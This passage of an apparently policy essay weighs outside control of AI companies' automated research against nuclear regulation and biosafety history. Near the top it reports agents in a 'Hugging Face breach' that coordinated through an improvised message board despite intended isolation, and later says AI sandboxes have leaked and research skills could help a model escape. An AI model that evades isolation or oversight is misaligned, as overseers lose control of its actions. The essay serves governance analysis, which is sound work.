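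This division of labour is already emerging. On November 29 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the British prime minister about AI companies' use of AI to build their next models. Inc. Russia reports that, according to the letter, AI plays a substantial part in more than 90% of Anthropic's research work. If AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, the institute expects companies to hand the checking to other AI systems, and any errors those systems miss could then affect later models. Ball's earlier essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) predicted that within a year or two AI would expand each leading company's effective workforce from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands. Human reviewers could read only a small fraction of what such a workforce produced.

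*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the institute, found in December that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. The institute also wrote in its letter that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much stronger systems, according to The Straits Times (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

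AI reviewers are tireless, read every line and catch errors that people miss. Companies can also assign a different model to each check, which should reduce shared blind spots, and AI may speed up safety research. But a company's most capable reviewer will often be its newest model, whose work most needs checking. Separate copies also don't always act independently. In the Hugging Face breach, about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation coordinated through an improvised message board.

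This argument is more speculative than the others, because the known breaches involved agents misbehaving during a task and do not show a flaw passing into a successor. It also applies to outside auditors. Ball expects any verification organisation to need AI for much of its work, and an auditor who used the audited company's own model would inherit that model's blind spots. The argument therefore supports checks by different people using different models, whether those people work inside or outside the company.

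### One company's rules bind no one else

Even if one company solved all these problems internally, the public's safety would still depend on its rivals. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have a 98% chance of getting through a year without a serious failure. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five do so is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance that at least one fails.

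If one of the five companies eliminated its own risk, the combined annual risk would fall only to 7.8%. If one were careless and had a 10% annual risk of failure, the combined risk would rise to 17%. To bring the combined risk down to 2%, each company would have to cut its own annual risk from 2% to about 0.4%.

Real failures would probably not be independent. Developers use similar methods and face similar competitive pressure, so an undiscovered weakness could affect them all. The table keeps each developer's risk at 2% and changes only how much of that risk is shared. In the middle row, each developer has a 1% chance of failing from a cause that hits all five and roughly a 1% chance of failing from a separate cause of its own.

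| How the risks are related | At least one developer fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.6% | About 1 in 300 million |
| About half shared | 5.9% | About 1% |
| Entirely shared | 2% | 2% |

Correlation makes a year with no failures more likely and a year in which every developer fails far more likely, while the average stays at one failure per ten years in every row. If a single failure could do irreversible harm, independent risks are worse, because each developer adds another chance of disaster. Shared risks are worse if the world could recover from one failure but not from five together. One company's compliance cannot remove most of the danger in either case.

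A company's rules also do not bind someone who steals its model weights, who can then run the model without the company's monitoring and restrictions. Other developers may soon reach the same capability without stealing anything. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

Good practice does spread between companies, as frontier safety frameworks did after Anthropic published the first. Anthropic may also be right that it shouldn't pause while its rivals continue. But if so, its own rules are not enough, because what it can safely promise depends on what those rivals do.

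A single government faces a similar problem. The Commons committee notes that most of the firms that build the most advanced models are based in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. A British regulator could be the final safeguard for activity in Britain but still have no power over a training run in another country.

### Would an outside body do any better?

Outsiders can know too little to regulate AI companies well. In the February essay, Ball opposed government safety standards for frontier models because he thought officials would write them badly and probably make safety worse. He thought the best available option was to trust the companies, provided that someone verified their claims. The Hugging Face breach, which happened after he wrote the essay, weakens the case for trust but does not show that officials would have written better rules.

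Funding is a related problem. The US government's testing body receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

How strong this objection is depends on what the outside body has to do. Writing detailed instructions for training a model safely would take expertise found mostly inside the companies. Refusing permission until a company has made a convincing case takes less expertise, because the company's own experts have to supply the evidence. The body would still need enough skilled staff to recognise a bad argument, and the American body would struggle with this on its present budget.

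The harm a slow regulator causes depends on whether the company must wait for its decision. If the company can continue in the meantime, a decision that takes a year could come after several generations of models. If the company must wait for approval, slow decisions delay useful products and medical research, and may let less careful developers catch up.

Outside overseers can also be captured, meaning that they come to serve the industry they are meant to check. Ball warns that verification organisations could lose their rigour, join the industry in lobbying for rules that keep newcomers out, or reduce the work to ticking boxes. A captured body could be worse than none if its approval persuaded the public that someone had checked. These risks are serious reasons to design outside control carefully, but they do not remove the conflicts of interest inside the companies. Capture is partly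 the same problem, since a captured regulator has begun to share the company's interests.

### Necessary, but not final

Internal compliance remains necessary because many failures happen too fast for anyone outside the company to stop. A company's own staff can cut off a research job almost at once, while a government inspector might not hear about the problem for weeks. Outside control also depends on records that the company keeps. If its logs are incomplete or its staff are afraid to report problems, an inspector has little evidence to examine. A company that neglected its own safeguards because it expected outside ones would therefore weaken both and leave everyone less safe.

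A final safeguard must be able to stop an activity even when the company wants to continue. Whoever holds that power must know about the activity, have the legal authority to halt it, and be able to enforce the order if the company refuses. They must also be independent enough to use the power, so their jobs and pay cannot depend on the company.

The pressures that companies already face cannot force them to stop. Auditors can publish a damning report, insurers can cancel a policy, customers can leave and employees can resign. These actions make it more expensive to continue, but a company can accept the losses if it expects its next model to be worth far more. A board of directors can order a halt, but that is still the company's own decision.

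The UK has no body with the necessary power. The Commons committee notes that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company assessments of a model differ. It recommends a separate regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services whose risks cannot be controlled. For a research loop, the power to pause training and testing matters most, because a rule that covered only public releases would not apply to a model that never leaves the company.

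A company may be willing to stop, but only an outside power can require it to. Some developers now accept part of this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, his proposals include independent safety tests and government authority to block models judged unsafe. The article also quotes critics who think these proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances.

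Governments could misuse that power too. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one. Published criteria and a right of appeal to the courts would make such misuse harder. But a court would have to rule quickly, and letting the disputed activity continue in the meantime would defeat the purpose of the order.

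## What does nuclear regulation show about outside control?

Nuclear energy is one of the few fields in which governments can already stop a dangerous activity that its operator wants to continue. An American utility needs a federal licence to run a reactor, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order it to shut the reactor down. International inspectors check that civilian nuclear material does not end up in bombs, and rival states have at times let each other's inspectors into sensitive plants. These arrangements have produced decades of results, including some serious failures.

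### Peer review after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The health effects were very minor, but the accident threatened every company with a reactor, because a frightened public was unlikely to distinguish between them. A presidential commission called for strict government standards and told the industry to set and police its own standards too. That December the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects its members' plants.

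After the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil companies. INPO's teams of about twenty people, many of them on loan from other companies' plants, spent five to six weeks on each inspection, including two weeks at the site. They graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the members' chief executives and revealed every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, though no plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

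Embarrassment alone would probably not have been enough, but the executives also knew that an accident at the worst plant could close the best ones. They therefore had reason to press the weakest company to improve and to lend it staff. Insurance added financial pressure, because the operators' mutual insurer charges less for plants with good INPO grades. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and none had ever tried.

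The third source of pressure was the regulator. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and more letters. But the plant shut only when the NRC ordered it to, more than two years after the first reports. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, which helped remove several top executives who were responsible.

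American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO reports in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* that the median plant is now available more than 93% of the time. Availability is an imperfect measure of safety, but a plant with constant faults could not run so steadily. The oil spill commission also found far fewer emergency shutdowns. Government rules became stricter over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

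The industry pays for INPO, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether it can be impartial. INPO also keeps its plant reports secret, arguing that staff would otherwise speak less freely. Two rules limit these risks. INPO must ensure that the NRC learns of any breach of federal regulations that INPO discovers, and it does not lobby for nuclear power. In the oil industry, by contrast, the American Petroleum Institute was both the main standard-setter and the chief lobbyist. One industry representative told the oil spill commission that the institute's safety standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator".

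AI companies similarly share a reputation, since a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all. But most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies and lost nothing by showing a neighbour how they ran a plant. An AI company that let a rival's engineers inspect its research would help that rival catch up. Peer reviewers would have to come from outside rival companies, or examine only safeguards and not research methods. A peer-review body would also need money. INPO spends about $110 million a year, roughly eleven times the budget of the US government's AI testing body, and matches industry salaries to hire people who know as much as those they inspect.

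Peer review spread abroad after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. In 1989, operators from many countries, including the Soviet Union, founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre, whose members include every American nuclear utility and two Chinese state-owned power companies. Companies can therefore review one another's safety even while their governments compete, although INPO reports that US export controls have reduced what it shares with WANO in recent years.

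### Resident inspectors and a captured regulator

The NRC has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear plants since 1978, a year before the Three Mile Island accident, and each plant now has at least two. According to an NRC description of the programme, they visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check that the company has fixed the problems it recorded. Employees can also bring safety concerns to them directly. Staff at an AI company would benefit a good deal from a similar inspector, because an employee who doubts the company's own reporting channel could speak to someone the company cannot fire.

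An inspector who spends years at the same plant may start to see things the way its staff do. The NRC therefore limits each posting to seven years, discourages inspectors from socialising with plant staff, and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with employees or contractors. These rules help protect the independence of individual inspectors, but they do little if the whole agency has lost its independence.

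On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut the power to its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament set up an independent inquiry, which reported in July 2012 that the disaster was "profoundly manmade". The regulator belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power, and knew less about the technology than the plant's owner, TEPCO. The inquiry concluded that TEPCO was in effect shaping its own regulation. The regulator and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cause a total loss of power, but the regulator did not make TEPCO fix the problem.

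Japan had laws, inspections and a nuclear regulator with legal powers, but the regulator lacked the independence and expertise to use those powers. A government that wants its AI companies to win an international race could create the same problem by making one department responsible for both promoting and restraining the industry.

Critics say the American regulator, the NRC, is now losing its independence too. In March 2026 its commissioners voted to cut routine inspection hours by an estimated 38%, though resident inspectors will stay at every plant, according to the NRC (2026). The agency argues that plants have become safer and that some types of inspection used many hours but found little. *Trump has undermined the agency*, a CNN article by Nilsen written before the vote, quotes an NRC employee who said inspectors had found problems that the plants had missed. Former NRC chair Allison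 Macfarlane, citing Fukushima, told Nilsen that the United States no longer has an independent nuclear regulator. Under an executive order from Trump, the White House budget office can now review the agency's reactor safety rules.

The agency's case for the cuts is weaker than it seems. Inspections may find few faults because the plants are safe, or because operators know that inspectors are coming. A long record without accidents does not show which explanation is right, and it makes oversight look like an unnecessary expense.

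### How safeguards keep track of bomb material

Preventing accidents is mostly a task for national regulators. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, instead checks that states do not secretly turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA checks known as safeguards.

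Safeguards start with a declaration. The state tells the agency what nuclear material it has, where it is, and how each plant works. Inspectors compare the plant's design with the building itself, so that a hidden pipe or an extra room has a chance of being noticed. The operator then keeps accounts much as a bank does, recording everything that enters or leaves. At intervals it measures its actual stock, and the inspectors calculate whether anything is missing:

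material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,900 kg should have 600 kg left. If it finds only 594 kg, 6 kg is missing. But an error of just 1% in measuring the 2,000 kg received would amount to 20 kg, so measurement error could easily explain the shortfall, and a much larger theft could go undetected.

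For that reason the agency supplements accounts with seals, cameras and inspections. Seals on equipment and containers reveal whether anyone has opened them, and cameras record what happens between visits. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, cites seals on reactor components and cameras over stores of spent fuel as examples. Inspectors count items, take measurements and samples, and check the seals. They look for known tricks, such as dummy fuel rods or material borrowed from another plant for the day of the inspection. A broken seal or a refusal to let inspectors in counts as a possible anomaly, even if no material is missing.

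How often inspectors must visit depends on two numbers. One is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the IAEA cannot rule out someone making a bomb. The other is the time needed to convert the material into metal bomb parts. The 2001 edition of the IAEA safeguards glossary sets out deadlines for detecting the theft of a significant quantity, which roughly follow this conversion time.

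| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | 1 month |
| Either of these in used reactor fuel | Same amounts | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

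The first two deadlines are looser than they should be. A state that stole plutonium metal could finish the parts for a bomb about three weeks before inspectors were due to notice. The quantities are also open to criticism. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium instead of 8. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, at its member states' expense. So the threshold reflects what governments are willing to spend as well as the physics of a bomb.

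These rules are still much more precise than any that exist for AI research. An inspector knows how much material has to be missing before it matters and how soon someone must detect the loss. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, where they found the declared material in place. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave the agency much wider powers to search, and inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme. Iraq had been working on several ways to enrich uranium, partly at undeclared sites and partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors had not been entitled to enter. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning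 shots as inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying away enrichment equipment.

The earlier inspections had confirmed that the material Iraq declared was where Iraq said it was, but not that the declaration was complete. In 1993 the agency began a programme to check for completeness as well, and in 1997 it adopted the Model Additional Protocol, an optional extra agreement for states. States that sign it must declare more, including some research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and take samples from surfaces to look for traces of undeclared work.

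An AI company's declaration would need the same caution, even if inspectors found no errors in it. The company could submit accurate logs for every experiment in its main data centre and run its important experiments somewhere else. Inspectors who could see only what the company declared would find nothing wrong.

The protocol came six years after the discoveries in Iraq and remains voluntary. According to an EU statement published by the EEAS, its diplomatic service, the agency had concluded by 2026 that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 states, and it was still evaluating 63 others that had the protocol in force. Showing that something does not exist takes a lot of information and often many years.

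Iran shows how quickly such knowledge can disappear. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors lost access to the damaged ones. Iran signed an agreement on inspection procedures that September (IAEA, 2026), but wrote to the agency in February 2026 that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable". PBS reported that inspectors had still visited each undamaged site at least once. At the damaged sites, the agency had lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material is. In a confidential report described in All Israel News' *IAEA has not inspected Iran’s nuclear facilities since Iran war began*, the agency could give no current figure for the country's stock of enriched uranium. The agency can report such problems, but it relies on its member states to act on them.

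### Agreements between rivals

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons internationally was also the most ambitious. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new UN commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. No state could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It had none, and under the American plan it would have had to open its territory and stop its research while the United States still had the weapons and the knowledge of how to make them.

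*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work that attributes the plan's failure to this imbalance, early Cold War tension, excessive secrecy, domestic politics and fears for national sovereignty. One of the studies concludes that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. That conclusion applies directly to any plan in which the leading AI country asks others to stop where they are.

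Later agreements required less and relied more on checking. In 1959 the United States began Project Vela, a research programme to detect nuclear tests from a distance, which paid for a worldwide network of earthquake sensors and developed satellites that could spot explosions in space and the atmosphere. A treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the United States launched the first Vela satellites that October. Underground tests remained legal, partly because sensors could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake, and the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow for doubtful cases.

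Even a good detector can produce evidence that is open to dispute, and a government that prefers not to confront a violator can often find a reason to doubt it. In September 1979, a Vela satellite recorded a double flash of light over the ocean between South Africa and Antarctica, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion. A White House panel decided it was probably something else, while other government scientists thought it was a bomb. The dispute has never been fully resolved.

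The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and by mid-1991 they had eliminated 2,692. Each side sent inspectors to watch the other's missiles being destroyed and to make short-notice visits to bases. Each also kept inspectors permanently at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile with a stage similar to part of a banned one, so American inspectors could X-ray missiles to tell the two apart without opening every one.

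These inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but the ban was permanent. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing and later deploying a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States no longer had the right to inspect. It withdrew in August 2019, ending the treaty. Inspections might not have saved the treaty, because Russia could have refused access or hidden the missiles. But when a ban outlasts its inspections, later disputes depend on intelligence that governments are often unwilling to publish.

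Argentina and Brazil reached a more durable arrangement. Both had military governments for much of the 1970s and 1980s, and both ran enrichment programmes outside full international safeguards. As relations improved, their presidents visited each other's secret plants. In 1991 the two countries founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants. The IAEA also inspects both countries. The mutual inspections continue, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024).

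ABACC had an easier start than a Chinese-American arrangement on AI would have. Neither Brazil nor Argentina had a bomb or a decisive lead to protect, and civilian leaders in both countries wanted to end the rivalry. Its design is still useful, because the two countries' own experts carry out the inspections and an international body checks both countries. Inspectors can also do their job without full access to commercial secrets. In 2004 Brazil hid parts of its centrifuges behind panels to protect their design, and after months of dispute the IAEA agreed to an inspection method that did not require a full view of them.

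### What carries over to AI research

Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and defends the comparison against critics who think the two technologies are too different. Hatz argues that people working on AI governance can take useful concepts from nuclear history, avoid methods that failed, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily, even where they can't copy any institution. This is a reasonable defence of studying the history, but a much weaker argument for any particular proposal, such as an "IAEA for AI", because a proposal worth discussing may still not work.

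The greatest difference between nuclear materials and AI is physical. Plutonium is scarce, radioactive and hard to make, and if someone steals 8 kg of it, an inventory can reveal the loss. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. A researcher can also carry a better training method out of the building in their memory. Soviet spies stole key ideas from the wartime American bomb project despite its extraordinary security, and one study in Hatz's review argues that AI secrets would leak at a similar rate.

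AI research also has no stable equivalent of the significant quantity. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year, but better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given capability. Any limit regulators set on training compute therefore goes out of date, and a research loop would make this happen faster. In the projection by Chan and colleagues, the first doubling of software quality after full automation takes about 4.5 months. If each doubling halved the compute needed, a limit set in January would be twice as high as it should be by the middle of May. The IAEA's one-year deadline for low-enriched uranium would be far too long at that pace.

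Chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material. They are physical and expensive, and very few companies can make the best ones. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while the controlled goods used in nuclear programmes each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. On this measure, chips should be easier to control than nuclear equipment. But they emit no radiation to help inspectors find hidden ones, and the same chip can be used to answer customers' questions or to run AI research. American inspectors at Votkinsk could use an X-ray to tell a banned missile from a permitted one. Chip inspectors would need to know where a chip is and have some technical means of telling what it is doing.

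Belfield also assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more compute, and acknowledges that big improvements in algorithms would weaken the case. Automated researchers would be trying to find such improvements. Control over chips would still limit how many experiments a company could run, but it would become a less reliable limit on what those experiments could produce.

The politics of nuclear weapons and AI also differ. After Hiroshima, no government could doubt what an atomic bomb did, but governments still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. One study in the review argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of weapons. States also controlled early nuclear research, while private companies lead in AI.

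The lessons from plant safety carry over best to AI because they do not depend on measuring a material. An AI company, like a reactor operator, has a known owner, staff and buildings, and a government can require it to show that its work is safe before proceeding. Resident inspectors could read its logs and hear from its employees, provided they answered to an agency with no duty to promote the industry. The right to look beyond what a company or state has declared would be worth copying from international safeguards, as would the practice of agreeing in advance what counts as an anomaly. Material accounting would work only for chips, and nuclear history offers no tested method of controlling algorithms or copied weights.

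## What does biosafety show about self-governing laboratories?

Biology offers the closest parallel to AI companies that promise to limit their own research, because biologists have limited theirs several times. Stix and colleagues looked at seven safety-critical industries and focused mostly on biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, because the harm these can cause is most like harm from AI in its speed, reach and irreversibility. Biology laboratories have also policed themselves under national rules for fifty years.

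### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar meeting

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the altered bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene among people. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Berg at first saw no real danger. But Mertz dropped the experiment, and Berg gave it up too.

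Their restraint did not bind other scientists. Two years later, some were requesting materials for the same kind of experiment, which left Berg "really shocked", as Time's *DOOMSDAY* reported. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of work with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms). One type could make bacteria toxic or resistant to antibiotics, and the other put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

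It helped that few laboratories could do this work and that none yet had a product to sell. But commercial interest soon followed. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique that November, while the pause was still in force. Both inventors had signed the letter, and one of them, Herbert Boyer, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, along with lawyers and journalists. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment.

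| Risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and small | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Creates new organisms that should be no more harmful or harder to treat | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces fine droplets |
| Moderate | Could well create a significant pathogen or disrupt an ecosystem | Air pressure kept below that outside, gloves, weakened host organisms |
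| High | Could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested hosts |

A few experiments were too dangerous even for the highest level. For example, scientists were to put off copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and growing more than 10 litres of an organism that made potentially harmful products.

The weakened hosts were strains of bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory, so an escape would matter less. Berg and colleagues expected these strains to make experiments safer by "many orders of magnitude", but insisted that researchers test them before relying on them. AI companies' sandboxes are the equivalent of the air lock, and they have leaked. The companies have no good equivalent of the weakened host, because the skills that make a model useful for AI research would also help it escape.

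The participants wanted strict rules at first and looser ones as knowledge improved, which is roughly what happened. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, judge that the early fears were greatly overstated and credit the system with allowing products such as human insulin. The same approach would be harder to apply to an AI research loop. The danger of copying a given gene stays the same while scientists learn more about it, but each turn of the loop produces a more capable model, so experience with one model may be of little use in judging the next.

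Critics of Asilomar, whom Yi cites, object that the scientists treated risk as a technical matter and left out most of the people the technology might affect. The scientists who decided when to resume the research were also the ones who wanted to do it.

### Committees inside the laboratory

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines in 1976. A researcher planning an experiment the guidelines cover describes it to their institution's biosafety committee. The committee sets the containment level and must approve riskier work before it starts. It has at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. A national advisory committee also reviewed the most novel proposals until NIH ended that role in 2019.

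Local committees need NIH's approval to lower a project's containment level, as NIH (2026) explains in a comparison of current and proposed rules. Institutions must report significant accidents and violations within 30 days, and exposures in high-containment laboratories immediately. If an institution breaks the rules, NIH can withdraw the institution's funding, including for other projects, which gives every scientist there a reason to care whether their colleagues follow the rules.

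This arrangement is good at catching carelessness, such as a laboratory choosing too low a containment level or failing to train its staff. Most committee members work for the institution that wants the research done, as reviewers inside AI companies do, but the committees also include outsiders and more of their work is public. According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of changes in research rules, NIH has published the committees' membership since June 2025 and has expected institutions to post the minutes of committee meetings.

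A draft policy that NIH proposed in August 2026 would go further by requiring institutions to post every incident report on a public website, including reports too minor to send to NIH. Currently, anyone who wants to see the reports must file a freedom of information request. The draft would also extend the rules from genetically modified organisms to natural pathogens and toxins, while letting one or a few committee members approve some low-risk experiments. NIH was still considering the draft in late November. AI companies have no comparable duty to publish their minor incidents.

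A committee depends on what researchers tell it, and competition can tempt them to leave things out. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing to copy the gene for insulin and used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Nobody was harmed, but the university's committee had not prevented the breach. Yi finds little evidence in these races that the rules effectively controlled the technology.

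### Laboratories that do not need the money

NIH's power comes from its grants. An institution that accepts them must apply NIH's rules to its privately funded projects too, but a company that takes no NIH money can ignore the rules. Imperiale and Casadevall note that private companies have complied voluntarily, but those in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have had to comply since 1977, when the city made the NIH rules compulsory for every laboratory within its limits.

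The gap remains half a century later. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published with the draft policy, asks for ideas on how to encourage compliance at institutions that NIH does not fund. In AI research, the gap would cover almost all the important work, because frontier developers get their money from investors and customers. A government could refuse to buy their models, which would cost them some revenue, but it has no research grant to withdraw.

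Legislation can close the gap. Since 2002, federal law has required any American laboratory that holds one of several dozen listed pathogens or toxins to register with the government, no matter who funds its work. Inspectors can visit, and staff with access must pass a security check. The law's weakness is its reliance on a list, since a scientist can make an unlisted organism more dangerous.

Suppliers offer another way to reach private laboratories. From July 2027, researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA only from companies that follow the government's screening policy. The rule applies to funded buyers, but a supplier that screens all its orders will check its private customers too. Chip makers and cloud companies could play a similar role in AI.

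### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which mutations might start a pandemic. Critics feared that the altered virus could start one. Both laboratories had high-level containment and local approval. But the local committees' job was to decide whether an experiment could be done safely, and they had no clear mandate to consider whether it should be done at all.

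In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause initially stopped about 20 projects, and NIH later exempted roughly half of them. It ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a review by a panel of federal officials. NIH would send the panel any proposal likely to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen, and the panel would weigh the benefits against the risks.

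By 2021 the panel had reviewed three projects. The number may have been low because very few scientists wanted to do such work. But the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether to refer it, and the rules exempted work on vaccines and disease surveillance. The department did not disclose who sat on the panel, so outsiders could not judge whether few projects needed review or the panel was missing most of those that did.

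The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and demanded a replacement policy within 120 days. The White House missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay. The new policy came more than ten months late. Meanwhile, NIH had paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026).

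*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026) bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. If a project only might produce such an outcome, an independent body must review it and should give its advice within 90 days, before the funding agency decides.

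Most projects will never reach that body, because the process starts with self-assessment. The scientist states in writing whether the research falls under the policy, and an official at the institution certifies the application. Each year, the review body may audit up to 25% of the answers that say the policy doesn't apply. A scientist who filed one false answer a year would have at least about a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of avoiding an audit for four years, and an audit might not detect the false answer.

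The penalties partly make up for this. A false answer can cost an institution its current federal funding and bar it from new life sciences funding for up to five years. Grant terms must also state that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay, which is the test for liability under the False Claims Act. That law lets an employee sue over a false claim and keep part of any money recovered. A scientist who finds that an experiment unexpectedly falls under the restrictions must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. An AI developer under a similar rule would have to sign a statement that its research was below an agreed trigger, and its staff would have a financial reason to expose a false one.

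Many scientists dislike the policy's wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks officials could apply it in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology said the country should spend money on safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

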